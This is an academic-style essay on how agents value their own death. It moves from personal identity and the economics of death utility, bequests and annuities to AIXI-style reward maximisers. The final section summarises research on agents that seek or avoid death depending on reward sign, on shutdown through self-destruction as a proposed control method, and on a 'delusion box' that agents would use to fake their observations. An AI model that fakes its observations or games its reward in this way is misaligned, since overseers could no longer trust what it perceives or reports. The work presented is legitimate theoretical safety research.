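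But sharing a body doesn't seem to be enough for self-concern. In *Asymmetric personal identity*, Sider imagines a man, Daytime Mitty, who learns that for years someone has been waking up in his body at night to fight crime. He has always dreamed of doing this, but he has no memory of it and never will. Sider thinks Daytime Mitty would not regard this as good news, and would see Nighttime Mitty as a lucky stranger using his body to live out his dream. The case is less convincing if we replace the crime-fighting with pain. If someone told Daytime Mitty that his body would be in agony tonight, he might well be frightened, even if he knew he wouldn't remember it.

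Parfit thought that psychological relations matter more than bodies. Two people are psychologically *connected* when, for example, one remembers the other's experiences or carries out the other's intentions. They are psychologically *continuous* when overlapping chains of such connections link them. A woman of eighty may remember nothing from when she was eight, but she can remember being forty, when she still remembered being eight.

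If the clinic builds two women instead of one, they can't both be identical to Ada, because they are not identical to each other. Yet each is as continuous with Ada as a single woman would have been, and it would be strange if building a second woman made the procedure a failure for Ada. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. Ada could have everything she reasonably wanted from living on, even if nobody on Saturday was strictly Ada.

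In *What counts as death?*, Karnofsky offers a simple view that he says shares Parfit's basic idea. He thinks that in an important sense he stops existing at every moment and a new person replaces him, and that his memories create the illusion of a single person who lasts through time. He cares a great deal about his replacements, for the same sorts of reasons that he cares about his friends. These future people share his personality and can continue his relationships and projects. He would therefore be happy for someone to vaporise him and build a copy somewhere else. If someone combined each half of his brain with half of another person's, he would care about the two resulting people more than about strangers, but less than about himself an hour from now.

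If Karnofsky is right, almost every plan involves a preference about a world in which the planner no longer exists. Much the same is true if Lewis's momentary slices are the ones who plan. On Karnofsky's view, Ada's goals that seemed existence-requiring become self-relational, and her death on Friday is unusual only because no close successor follows it. Karnofsky himself doesn't much mind whether his future selves exist, as an end in itself. He cares more that his projects and relationships would end without them, though he says other people could accept his view and still care a lot about the existence of their future selves.

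Another essayist reaches a similar view more hesitantly. He finds it compelling that if someone made two identical copies of him, there would be no fact about which was really him. He might then identify with anyone sufficiently like him, however distant in space or time, or set the standard so high that in practice only a copy of his brain could meet it. But if the universe already contains many copies of him, he doesn't understand what it means to expect to be one of them rather than another. Until somebody understands this better, he would much prefer to have his brain copied without destroying the original.

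### Choosing between successors

Suppose that Ada values her successors in proportion to their similarity to her. An exact copy has a similarity of 1, someone with about half her memories and character has a similarity of 0.5, and a stranger has a similarity of 0. If *s* is a successor's similarity and *g* is how well that successor's life goes, then

u = s₁·g₁ + s₂·g₂ + …

Ada can choose what a clinic will do after her body dies. In future P, it builds one exact copy of her, whose life is worth 30. In future Q, it builds four successors who are each half similar to her, with lives worth 20 each, and one stranger, whose life is worth 500. Ada weights each life by the person's similarity to her, so the stranger adds nothing to her utility. P is worth 30 to her and Q is worth 4 × 0.5 × 20 = 40, so she prefers Q.

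She would choose differently if she counted her successors in another way:

| What Ada counts | P | Q | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her original body | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| Only exact copies | 30 | 0 | P |
| All successors, weighted by similarity and added | 30 | 40 | Q |
| All successors, weighted by similarity and averaged | 30 | 20 | P |

We get the last row by dividing the total by the sum of the weights, which is 1 in P and 2 in Q. Whether to add or average also matters in the dispute about the coupon. One commenter noted that a woman who doesn't know which room she is in will pay two-thirds if she adds the interests of her possible selves and half if she averages them.

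In the original L and D, everyone who outlives the woman is a stranger, so the weights add up to 0. The woman who adds gets 0 for both and is indifferent, but the woman who averages would have to divide by 0, so her average is undefined.

Ada can hold any of these rankings whether or not the successors *are* Ada. Someone who thinks an exact copy is Ada will say that she survives in P, and someone who disagrees will say that P contains only a person like her. They disagree only about whether P is a world in which she no longer exists.

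She still has to decide *which* Ada her successors should resemble. Twenty years of ordinary life could leave her only half-similar to the woman she is on Thursday. If she always measures similarity from her current self, her values will drift, and a copy she now values at 1 may later be worth only 0.5 to her. Like the agent whose concern narrows, she has a motive to freeze her standard before it changes.

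### Whether someone like Ada might recur

The man who put the survival of his species second suggested that someone with his utility function might exist again some day. This could give a selfish agent a reason to care about the species. If a mind like Ada's can arise again only where there are people, then she has a chance of a successor under L but not under D.

Let *p* be the probability that someone with similarity *s* to Ada eventually appears under L, and suppose that nobody like her can appear under D. If that person's life would be worth *g*, then

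u(L) − u(D) = p·s·g.

With a one-in-a-million chance of a half-similar person whose life is worth 100, the difference is 0.00005, which is enough to break the tie between L and D. But if a better supper on Thursday is worth 1 to Ada, it outweighs the future of her species by a factor of 20,000, so she would choose D with the better supper.

The chance might be higher if later people could deliberately rebuild her from her letters and other records. No one knows how much information that would take. The essayist who worries about copies has wondered whether his blog posts and tweets might be enough, but he hasn't seen even a rough estimate.

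Even with better odds, this argument gives Ada a strange concern for her species. She has no reason to mind the suffering of people unlike her unless it affects the chance or quality of a recurrence. If the person like her would have a miserable life, *g* is negative and she should prefer D. If the universe is so large that it contains people just like her whatever she does, they will exist under D too, so L is no longer her only chance of a successor.

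The argument also requires that similarity matters by itself. Someone who happens to have Ada's character ten thousand years from now won't remember her life or carry out her intentions. Parfit's reasons for caring about the woman from the clinic depend largely on such connections. If Ada wants her own story to continue, someone who resembles her by chance may not satisfy that desire.

A more ambitious argument appears in *An analysis of decision-making under uncertainty about personal identity*, an essay that the forum LessWrong rejected. It starts from the fact that nobody can experience their own absence, and concludes that a self-interested agent can't be certain its experience will end, so it must treat everyone's welfare as possibly its own. But we can have excellent evidence for things we will never experience. Even if Ada shouldn't be completely certain, a small doubt justifies giving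 only a small weight to other people's experiences.

In all these arguments, Ada has a stake in L because she, or someone who is as good as her for her purposes, might live in it. If she cares only about her own experiences and those of people like her, and she knows that neither she nor anyone like her will ever exist under L or D, she is again indifferent between them.

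## What utility to give to being dead

An agent who is indifferent between L and D assigns both the same utility. The value of that utility has not mattered so far, because Ada dies on Friday whatever she chooses. But most agents can reduce their chance of dying, for example by wearing a seat belt or refusing a dangerous job, and how far they go to do so depends partly on how the utility of being dead compares with the utility of staying alive. Economists who study these choices have therefore had to assign a utility to death. Their models separate two questions that people treat as one when they say that an agent's utility is "zero when it is dead".

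### Level and slope

Greta has wealth *w* and will die this year with probability *p*. Let u(w) be the utility of living with that wealth, and let v(w) be her death utility, the value she gives to dying and leaving the wealth behind. Then

EU = (1 − p)·u(w) + p·v(w).

The *level* of v relative to u determines how much risk of death she accepts. The *slope* of v, written v′(w), is the rate at which v rises with *w*, and it determines whether she cares how much she leaves. If v is the same for every *w*, its slope is zero, and she is indifferent between leaving a fortune and leaving nothing.

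She might still care about other things that happen after her death, and give L a higher death utility than D. We can conclude that she is indifferent to all of them only if v is constant in every respect.

### The price of a small reduction in risk

Suppose Greta can pay to lower *p* slightly, perhaps by choosing a better surgeon. Lowering *p* by a small amount dp raises her expected utility by (u − v)·dp, because she exchanges that much chance of v for the same chance of u. Paying dw lowers it by ((1 − p)·u′ + p·v′)·dw, because she will have less to live on if she survives and will leave less if she dies. The most she would pay makes the gain and the loss equal, so

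dw/dp = (u − v) / ((1 − p)·u′ + p·v′).

The numerator is what she would lose by dying. The denominator is what an extra dollar is worth to her before she knows whether she will live.

Let u(w) be the square root of *w*, let *w* be $1,000,000 and let *p* be 0.001. Then u is 1,000 and u′ is 0.0005. If Greta's death utility is 0 however much money she leaves, the price per unit of probability is 1,000 / (0.999 × 0.0005), or about $2.0 million. She would therefore pay about $200 to reduce her risk of death by one in ten thousand. If ten thousand people like her each paid that much, they would together spend $2 million to prevent one death on average, which is why economists call the figure the value of a statistical life.

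Hilda is like Greta, except that her death utility is −1,000 whatever she leaves. For her the top line is 2,000 and the price is about $4.0 million, so she would pay about $400 for the same reduction. Hilda values staying alive twice as much as Greta does, but neither woman would pay anything to decide who gets her million dollars after she dies.

We got Hilda's utilities from Greta's by subtracting 1,000 from v alone, which is why the price changed. Subtracting it from u as well would bring the gap back to 1,000 and the price back to $2.0 million, since a constant added to every outcome makes no difference. We can't tell whether "zero when dead" describes somebody desperate to live or somebody barely attached to life until we know what numbers she gives to living. (The same is true of a machine that receives zero reward once it is dead.)

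Slope and level can vary separately. The table adds two women whose death utilities rise with how much they leave. The last column shows roughly what each woman would pay a lawyer to ensure that her heirs, rather than nobody, get her money if she dies this year.

| Death utility v(w) | Its value at $1,000,000 | Price of risk reduction | Fee to protect her estate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Greta) | 0 | $2.0 million | $0 |
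| −1,000 (Hilda) | −1,000 | $4.0 million | $0 |
| ½√w − 500 | 0 | $2.0 million | $1,000 |
| ½√w − 1,500 | −1,000 | $4.0 million | $1,000 |

The price of risk reduction depends on the level of v, and the lawyer's fee depends on its slope. The slope also enters the formula for the price, but it hardly matters when *p* is one in a thousand. In a model in the textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory*, people can spend separately on precautions, which raise their chance of surviving, and on life insurance, which raises what their heirs receive if they die. Greta and Hilda would buy only precautions.

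### How the level can make death attractive

Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, considered a person with no heirs and no concern for others. He gave death a constant utility M, which could be positive or negative, then subtracted M from the utilities of both living and dying, so that death counted as zero. He did the same for lifetimes, in which a person gets some utility in each year she lives and M in every year after that. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, an endless stream of M a year is worth 50 times M today, and we can subtract this amount from the value of every possible life. This leaves the sum, over the years she lives, of the difference in utility between being alive and being dead.

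So we can assign utility to an agent on Saturday, when she doesn't exist, without implying that she feels anything then. M is only the standard she uses to judge another year of life.

Rosen also found that a high enough M can make a cautious person gamble with her life. Ivy is like Greta, but her death utility is 600. Living on $1,000,000 is worth 1,000 to her, so she prefers it to dying. Now offer her a place in a grim club. Every member puts in $1,000,000, about 31 per cent of them die, and the survivors divide the money, which gives them $1,440,000 each. Joining is worth

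0.694 × 1,200 + 0.306 × 600 ≈ 1,017,

so she joins. Greta would refuse, because with a death utility of 0 the club is worth only 833 to her. Both women have constant death utilities and are equally averse to gambling with money when their lives are not at stake. Ivy joins only because the level of v is higher, and she doesn't mind that her heirs, if she had any, would get nothing.

Milder clubs of this kind are called tontines, and Rosen used one in his main calculation. He assumed that the dead leave their wealth to the other members, so Greta has slightly more than $1,000,000 if she survives. This lowers her price for safety from about $2.0 million to about $1.0 million, and Hilda's from about $4.0 million to about $3.0 million. Members who are more likely to survive are also more likely to claim a share, so they must accept smaller payouts. Prices like these therefore depend on what happens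 to people's money when they die, even if they don't care what happens to it.

### When death is likely

The slope of v matters more as *p* rises. Suppose Greta has a 90 per cent chance of dying. Her price is now 1,000 / (0.1 × 0.0005), or $20 million, so she would give nearly $20,000 for one extra chance in a thousand of surviving. She gives up money easily because it is of use to her only if she lives, and she probably won't. Suppose another woman has the same death utility at her current wealth, but hers rises with wealth according to v(w) = ½√w − 500. Her price is about $3.6 million, because the money she spends would otherwise probably go to her heirs.

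John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser described this pattern in 1996, and economists call it the "dead-anyway" effect. Their explanation assumes that people can't buy annuities or life insurance, which would let them move money between the outcome in which they live and the one in which they die. In *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, Felder showed that even with perfect insurance markets, a risk-averse person who doesn't care about her estate will pay more for safety when the risk is higher. Rosen's tontine suggests a different reason for this. The few people who survive a very dangerous year divide the wealth of the many who don't, so each survivor is richer and has more to lose by dying.

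### Saving for a life of unknown length

How people save is better evidence of whether they care about what they leave behind than how much they pay for safety. Early economic models of saving usually assumed that people knew when they would die. According to Milevsky, in *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*, Menahem Yaari set out to change this while writing his doctoral thesis at Stanford in the early 1960s. The result was Yaari (1965), *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*.

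In a simplified yearly form, the consumer in Yaari's model chooses how much to spend each year so as to maximise

Σ βᵗ·(Sₜ·u(cₜ) + mₜ·v(bₜ)).

Here Sₜ is the probability that she is alive in year *t*, cₜ is what she spends in that year, mₜ is the probability that she dies at the end of it, and bₜ is what she leaves if she does. The factor β is the weight she gives next year compared with this year. A consumer has a *bequest motive* if v rises with *b*.

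Without a bequest motive, v is a constant. She can't change the probabilities in this model, so all the terms that contain v add up to a fixed amount, and we can drop them. Greta, Hilda and Ivy would therefore save in exactly the same way, and nobody could discover the level of their death utilities from their bank statements. What remains is the sum of the utilities of her spending, each weighted by the probability that she will be alive to enjoy it. Ponthiere, in *Lifetime Well-Being*, calls this weight a biological discount factor. (He adds that if parents also count their children's lifetime well-being, and the children count their own children's, the sum can run on for ever.)

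Suppose Greta has retired with $100,000. She will certainly live through this year, has an even chance of living through the next, and will then die. Ignore interest and set β to 1. If she can only use an ordinary savings account, she maximises √c₁ + ½·√c₂ by spending $80,000 this year and keeping $20,000 for the next. If she dies after the first year, her heirs get the $20,000. She saved it in case she lived to need it, not to leave it to them, so economists call it an accidental bequest.

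Now suppose she can buy an annuity, a contract that pays her only while she is alive. Half the buyers die before the second year, so a fairly priced annuity pays each survivor $2 for every $1 paid in. Greta should put all her savings into the annuity rather than the savings account, because it pays twice as much if she lives, and she doesn't care that it pays nothing if she dies. She spends $66,667 this year and puts the other $33,333 into the annuity, which pays her $66,667 next year if she is alive. She leaves nothing when she dies. This is Yaari's best-known result, that a consumer without a bequest motive should put all her savings into annuities if they are fairly priced.

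Her risk of dying also no longer shifts her spending towards the first year, because it halves both the weight she gives to spending in the second year and the price of that spending.

Give her a bequest motive, with v(b) = ½√b, and she no longer wants to annuitise everything. *Life cycle insurance, bequest motives and annuity loads* (2023) explains why by comparing an annuity to *selling* life insurance, since the buyer's estate gives something up when the buyer dies. She goes on exchanging her estate for income until an extra dollar is worth as much to her left to her heirs as spent on herself:

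u′(c) = v′(b).

With these functions, that means leaving a quarter of what she spends in a year. She spends $57,143 each year and leaves $14,286 whenever she dies. After the first year she has $42,857 left. She puts two-thirds of it into the annuity and keeps the rest in the savings account. Adding a constant to v would not change any of these figures.

Yaari's result rests on strong assumptions, which Davidoff, Brown and Diamond list in *Annuities and Individual Welfare* (2005): people maximise expected utility, their utility in one year doesn't depend on what they spent in others, they are uncertain only about when they will die, they have no bequest motive, and annuities are fairly priced. The paper also gives weaker conditions under which people should still annuitise everything. For instance, prices need not be exactly fair as long as annuities pay survivors more than comparable investments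 do, but the assumption that people have no bequest motive is harder to drop.

### Do people act like Greta?

Lockwood (2018) reports in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* that only about 5 per cent of American retirees buy an annuity that lasts for life. This does not by itself show that the other 95 per cent want to leave money to somebody.

But there are other reasons not to buy an annuity. Reichling and Smetters (2015) point out in *Optimal Annuitization with Stochastic Mortality and Correlated Medical Costs* that a serious illness shortens life expectancy. The annuity is then worth less, because it will probably make fewer payments, just when medical bills make money most useful. In their model, most households should hold no annuities, and many should hold negative amounts, meaning they should buy life insurance. They get this result without assuming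 that anybody cares about heirs.

If bequest motives were the main explanation, we would also expect people with them to buy fewer annuities than people without them. Most studies have found no such difference on average, according to *What matters in the annuitization decision?*, though the motive may matter for rich people. So the annuity figures show that most people don't behave like Yaari's consumer, but they don't show why.

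Slow spending in old age is just as hard to interpret. A retired man with $500,000 in the bank may intend it for his daughter, or he may be afraid of needing a nursing home, and his bank balance would be the same either way. Lockwood separated the two motives by looking at saving and insurance together. A year in an American nursing home cost about $84,000 in 2010, and few retirees have insurance that covers it. Those who don't have to keep a large reserve, which goes to their heirs if they stay healthy. Greta would consider that a waste, so she has a strong reason to buy insurance and spend the reserve. Someone with a bequest motive has much less reason to, because she values what her heirs would get if she never needs care.

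Lockwood followed 3,386 single American retirees aged 65 and over from 1998 to 2008 and fitted a model to their saving and insurance choices. Without a bequest motive, the model couldn't fit both. The retirees had to be very worried about the cost of care to spend their savings as slowly as they did, but with that much worry, more of them would have bought insurance. The model predicted that 15.3 per cent would have it, when only 5.6 per cent did. With a bequest motive, the model predicted 4.3 per cent and also matched the saving better.

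The motive he estimated is strong, but only for people with money to spare. In a simple problem where someone divides her wealth *w* between spending and an immediate bequest, she leaves

b = 0.96 × (w − $17,100)

if *w* is above $17,100, and otherwise nothing. Out of $100,000 she would leave about $79,600. This makes bequests a luxury, which would explain why the motive is hard to detect among people with average savings.

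A conventional statistical test would reject even the better model (p = 0.03). People also go without insurance for reasons unrelated to heirs. Some fail to plan, and insurers would turn down between an eighth and a quarter of 65-year-olds. Lockwood answers that failing to plan and relying on relatives are mostly habits of people with little wealth, yet even in the richest quarter only 17 per cent have this insurance. His evidence is good reason to think that Greta is not a typical retiree, but only if he has included the other important reasons for saving.

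### Savers without children

Norway offers a cleaner test because the state pays for almost all nursing care and medical treatment, so retirees have much less need to save for illness. In *Saving after Retirement and Preferences for Residual Wealth*, Fella, Holm and Pugh (2024) used tax records from 2005 to 2013, which cover the wealth of the whole population. They left out the richest 1 per cent and fitted a model to changes in wealth between the ages of 70 and 90. When they removed the bequest motive from the model, average wealth at 85 was about $300,000, compared with an actual average of about $1,300,000.

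They then let the strength of the motive differ between households with and without children, and found almost no difference. Both estimates are imprecise, especially the one for childless households, but they are so large that the imprecision hardly matters. In the model, a single person who was certain to die at the end of the year would set aside more than 99.9 cents of each extra dollar for her estate, whether or not she had children. Even if the true strength were a tenth of the estimate, she would set aside more than 99 cents.

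Fella and colleagues doubt that people care as much about leaving money to nephews and friends as to their own children. When single Norwegians with children died in 2013, about 86 per cent of what they left went to children and grandchildren. The three economists therefore speak of a "utility of residual wealth", which they think reflects more than a wish to help one's heirs.

Economists have drawn opposite conclusions about bequest motives from similar comparisons of how people with and without children save. In the 1980s Michael Hurd found that Americans in both groups ran down their wealth at similar rates. He assumed that childless people have no bequest motive, which savings data alone can't confirm or rule out, and concluded that parents have hardly any. Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton dropped that assumption in 2007 and attributed about half of all bequeathed wealth to a bequest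 motive, which they found in some childless people too.

### What an estate can tell us

The Norwegian result matters here because a taste for wealth need not be a preference about what happens after death. Suppose Greta likes being rich because it makes her feel safe and important. She will go on saving until she dies and leave a large estate, but if someone burned the money after her death, she would have lost nothing she wanted, so her goal is existence-requiring. An economist could still describe her savings very well with a function v(w) that rises steeply, because in the data she looks just like somebody who wants to leave a fortune. The fitted function measures how much wealth she keeps until death, which may be quite different from how she ranks the histories that follow it.

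Selfish people can also leave money on purpose. *Is the selfish life-cycle model more applicable in Japan*, a survey of research on saving, gives the example of parents who promise an inheritance so that their children will look after them. Such a parent wants the care, which she receives while she is alive. If she could secretly revoke the will in her last hour, she would have no reason not to. A father who signs his will for the pleasure of feeling generous also has no stake in whether it is carried out, as long as he dies believing it will be.

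How people act when they learn they may die soon helps to narrow this down. Kværner's *How large are bequest motives?* studied 700,000 people and found that those who received bad news about their health became more likely to give wealth to the next generation and gave more. Worse diagnoses led to larger gifts, whether or not the illness was a kind that requires care from relatives. People who only like having money would have kept it, and the pattern also makes it less likely that the gifts were made in exchange for care. But a mother who gives her daughter her savings may want to be alive to see her enjoy them. That is concern for her daughter, and it would be surprising if it ended with the mother's death, but the gift doesn't show that it continues.

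To isolate a preference about the world after death, we would have to vary what happens to the estate while keeping the owner's experiences, beliefs and treatment by others the same, as Ada's case does with L and D. Ordinary data on saving can't do this, because people who leave money and their families nearly always know who will get it.

Dying penniless doesn't show that someone is indifferent to what happens after they die, either. Under Lockwood's formula, a woman with $15,000 leaves nothing even though she has the same bequest motive as her richer neighbours. Other people give everything away before they die, or believe inheritances are bad for children. And someone may have no wish to leave money but care a great deal whether the people she leaves behind live or die.

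## Reward-maximising agents that can die

Economists have to infer the utility people assign to death from their behaviour, but we can write a mathematical agent's utility function ourselves. One such agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 to model an agent that can learn any environment a computer program could simulate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats the theory built around AIXI as the best available account of machine intelligence in the limit.

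### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI acts and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter defined the agent's utility as the sum of its future rewards, and later versions usually give less weight to more distant rewards. AIXI's utility function is therefore experience-based, like the perception-only design for a selfish agent that Wei Dai described.

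AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, so it begins by considering every program that might be producing its percepts. Every program gets some weight, which halves with each extra bit of length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) traces the policy of keeping every theory that fits the observations to Epicurus, whose argument about death came up earlier. As percepts arrive, AIXI shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them best. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will choose its later actions the same way.

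No computer could run AIXI, because running it would require knowing what infinitely many programs do. It is still useful here because people can prove theorems about it.

### Missing probability

Some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. No general method can identify all of these in advance, so AIXI has to keep them among the programs it considers. As a result, the probabilities it gives to the next percept may add up to less than 1. For example, one hypothesis might give a probability of 0.6 to a bright room and 0.3 to a dark room, with the remaining 0.1 not assigned to any percept.

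Mathematicians call an assignment of this kind a semimeasure. It works like a probability distribution, except that the probabilities of all the ways a history could continue may add up to less than the probability of the history so far. If *h* is the history up to now, *a* is the agent's next action and ν is the semimeasure, the shortfall is

L(h, a) = 1 − [ν(e₁ given h, a) + ν(e₂ given h, a) + …],

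where e₁, e₂ and so on are all the possible percepts.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed interpreting this shortfall as the probability that the agent dies at that step. They defined death as receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. In this theory, an agent is a rule for choosing an action after each percept, so without a new percept it cannot choose an action. For any series of death risks, such as 1 per cent today and 5 per cent tomorrow, some semimeasure has exactly those shortfalls.

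Death could also be a state that the agent enters and never leaves, in which the environment keeps sending the same "death percept" and the same reward whatever the agent does. Martin and colleagues proved that if this reward is 0, every policy has the same value as it would if the percepts stopped. This is because a policy's value is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by its probability and by a weight that depends on when it arrives, and rewards of 0 add nothing to that sum.

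So AIXI has a death utility although nobody gave it one. Economists could choose Greta's death utility separately from the utility of staying alive, but AIXI's reward for each step spent dead is fixed at 0, and the designer can only choose whether the rewards for living lie above or below that.

### Agents that avoid death and agents that seek it

That choice can determine whether the agent tries to live. Martin and colleagues first considered an agent that already knows its environment, so that mistaken beliefs could not explain its behaviour. They assumed that its rewards stay within fixed limits and that at least one available action always has a nonzero expected value.

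If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that it knows will kill it at once. Dying is worth 0, and by assumption some other action has a nonzero value, which must be positive. If all the rewards are negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever it can, because every way of staying alive is worth less than 0.

Adding a number to every reward can change an agent's choices because a longer life contains more rewards. A change of −1 to each reward lowers the total more for an agent that survives for a hundred steps than for one that survives for two. Ada's choices stayed the same in the earlier example because we added 100 to the utility of every outcome, which raised them all equally.

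Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested that a designer could control an artificial agent by giving it negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, rather than make itself dangerously intelligent. They added that an agent trying to destroy itself would also be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to do so.

### The perilous environment

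An agent can also change its mind about risks short of certain death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the history ends before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on, so the weights add up to 1.

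An agent that always takes the safe action gets

1·(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 1.

An agent that always takes the risky action has a ½ chance of living to collect the first reward, a ¼ chance of collecting the second and a ⅛ chance of collecting the third. It gets

2·(½·½ + ¼·¼ + ⅛·⅛ + …) = 2·⅓ = ⅔.

The safe policy is better. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the safe action gives −2 and the risky one −1. The safe policy is then worth −2·1 = −2, and the risky policy is worth −1·⅓ = −⅓. The risky policy is now better, although the difference between the two rewards hasn't changed.

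We can see where the reversal comes from by adding any number *c* to both rewards. The safe policy collects rewards with a total weight of 1, and the risky policy collects, on average, rewards with a total weight of ⅓. Their values become

safe: 1 + c

risky: ⅔ + ⅓·c.

The two are equal when *c* is −½, so subtracting more than a half reverses the choice. If we subtract 0.6, the reward is 0.4 for the safe action and 1.4 for the risky one. Every reward is still positive, and the agent would never choose certain death, but the risky policy is worth about 0.47 and the safe one only 0.4. Adding to the rewards favours the safe policy. If we add 100, the safe policy is worth 101 and the risky one 34, and the agent would take the risk only for a far larger reward.

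We could prevent this by adding an explicit death state and subtracting 3 from its reward as well. Under the risky policy, two-thirds of the total weight falls on the death state, so the policy would be worth −⅓ + ⅔·(−3) = −7/3. The safe policy, worth −2, would be better by ⅓, as it was at the start.

People who train ordinary learning systems face the same difficulty when some tasks end sooner than others. One way to train a system is to infer a reward function from people's choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. Adding a constant to the function may not change the choices it predicts, so the constant can't be inferred from the data, much as the level of Greta's death utility couldn't be inferred from her bank statements. Yet the constant can affect whether the trained system tries to finish a task or prolong it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking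 it for Reward* (2023) describes a remedy, which is to act as though the system stays for ever in a final state where the reward is 0. But *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that this assumes people think the time after the end is worth nothing. They may not if, for instance, finishing one task frees the system to start another useful one.

### What a survivor believes

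So far the agent has known its true chance of dying. AIXI has to estimate that chance, and Martin and colleagues found that its estimate is biased in one direction.

An agent might consider two hypotheses. Under the first, which is true, each step carries a 10 per cent chance of death. Under the second, the agent gets the same percepts in the same proportions but is never at risk. If the agent starts out thinking the first hypothesis is nine times as likely as the second, it estimates its chance of dying at the next step at 9 per cent. Each time it survives, the odds on the first hypothesis shrink by a tenth, because that hypothesis gave survival a probability of only 0.9. After 50 steps, the odds have fallen from 9 to about 0.05, and the agent puts its chance of dying at the next step at less than 0.5 per cent, although it is still 10 per cent.

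The agent has applied the rules of probability correctly. Its trouble is that the only event that could raise the odds on the dangerous hypothesis, relative to the safe one, is its own death, and it can't learn anything from that. (Only about one agent in 200 would survive for those 50 steps, so most of the agents whose estimates would have become badly wrong are dead.)

The general theorem applies to AIXI when a program could compute the true environment. AIXI's hypotheses already include the risk-free counterpart of that environment. As AIXI keeps surviving, its estimated chance of dying at the next step tends to 0, whatever the true chance is. The proof relies on AIXI's way of weighting programs by length, so the result need not hold for an agent that weights them differently.

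The theorem covers only the actions AIXI takes. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, its survival is no evidence about what would happen if it jumped, because both hypotheses predicted that it would survive if it stayed away. It can therefore become sure that it will not die while still believing that it could die.

AIXI might value its life as highly as Greta values hers and still give up almost nothing to protect it, because it now believes its risk of death is low.

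### Utilities for histories that stop

A sum of rewards is only one way to value what an agent perceives and does. Wyeth and Hutter replaced it with a utility function *u* that can take any history of actions and percepts as input, whether the history ends or goes on forever. Percepts no longer need to include rewards, but whoever writes the function must decide what each history that ends is worth. Under the sum of rewards, this value was already fixed as the total received before the history ended.

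This freedom allows an agent to care how it dies, because its death utility need not be constant. Suppose Ada's function gives one point for each pleasant day, plus 20 points if the last thing she perceives is a message that her brother is safe. For the same number of pleasant days, she will prefer dying just after such a message to dying without one. Another agent might be willing to stop just after finishing a proof but not just before.

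There is still no way for such a function to rank L above D once the percepts agree. If a coin toss on Saturday decides between them, Ada's history of actions and percepts, *h*, is the same in both cases, so

u(L) = u(h) = u(D).

This is stricter than the earlier derivation of indifference, under which Ada could care whether her brother was really well on Thursday. Here she values a false message that he is safe exactly as much as a true one.

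If Ada makes the choice herself, the two histories do differ, because actions are part of the input. Her function could give 10 points for pressing a button marked "L" and none for pressing one marked "D", but she would then value pressing the button rather than what it brings about. If somebody secretly crossed the wires so that pressing "L" brought about D, she would perceive no difference. She would still press "L", get her 10 points and die, and D would take effect on Saturday.

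In the same way, an agent whose utility depends only on its observations has a motive to fake them. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its observations as it likes. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use the box, since it could then receive the highest reward at every step. If Ada had one, she would program it to deliver the message about her brother and not worry about him.

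Wyeth and Hutter also required *u* to be continuous, which roughly means that histories that agree for a very long time must have nearly the same utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can claim a prize only once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t if claimed at step *t*. The agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it never claims the prize.

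The condition rules out at least one simple self-referential goal. An agent that wants only to live for ever would give 1 to every endless history and 0 to every history that stops. Two histories could then match for any number of years and still differ in value by 1, because one eventually stops and the other doesn't. An agent that values each further year of life, but values distant years less and less, meets the condition.

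### Whether the missing probability is death

AIXI's missing probability may have little to do with dying. Wyeth and Hutter said they knew of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and suggested that a program that stops producing percepts may only have stopped making predictions. In that case, the agent should conclude that it doesn't know what comes next, and many more percepts may follow.

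This fits the way AIXI represents itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is running the player. If a rock crushes the character, the player might expect to see a black screen from then on, with the buttons having no effect. The black screen is still an endless series of percepts, with no missing probability. Conversely, a program may stop producing percepts when nothing dangerous is happening.

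Ring and Orseau used "mortality" in another sense, to mean that the environment contains the agent's code and can overwrite it. An agent could lose its goals this way while still receiving percepts. AIXI cannot properly represent this possibility because no program on its list is powerful enough to contain AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory of agents that are part of the environments they reason about.

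To treat the shortfall as ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter considered all the ordinary probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In the two-room example, the bright room could have any probability from 0.6 to 0.7, with the dark room making up the rest. They then valued each policy by its lowest expected utility under any of these distributions.

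Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to a bright room and 0.3 to a dark room, leaving 0.1 unassigned. The death interpretation treats the missing 0.1 as death, with reward 0, while the worst-case interpretation adds it to the room with the lower reward. If the bright room's reward is 1 and the dark room's is 0, both give an expected reward of 0.6. The two agree whenever the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst possible future is then an endless run of zeros. If the dark room's reward is instead 0.5, the death interpretation gives 0.6 + 0.3·0.5 = 0.75 and the worst-case interpretation gives 0.6 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.8.

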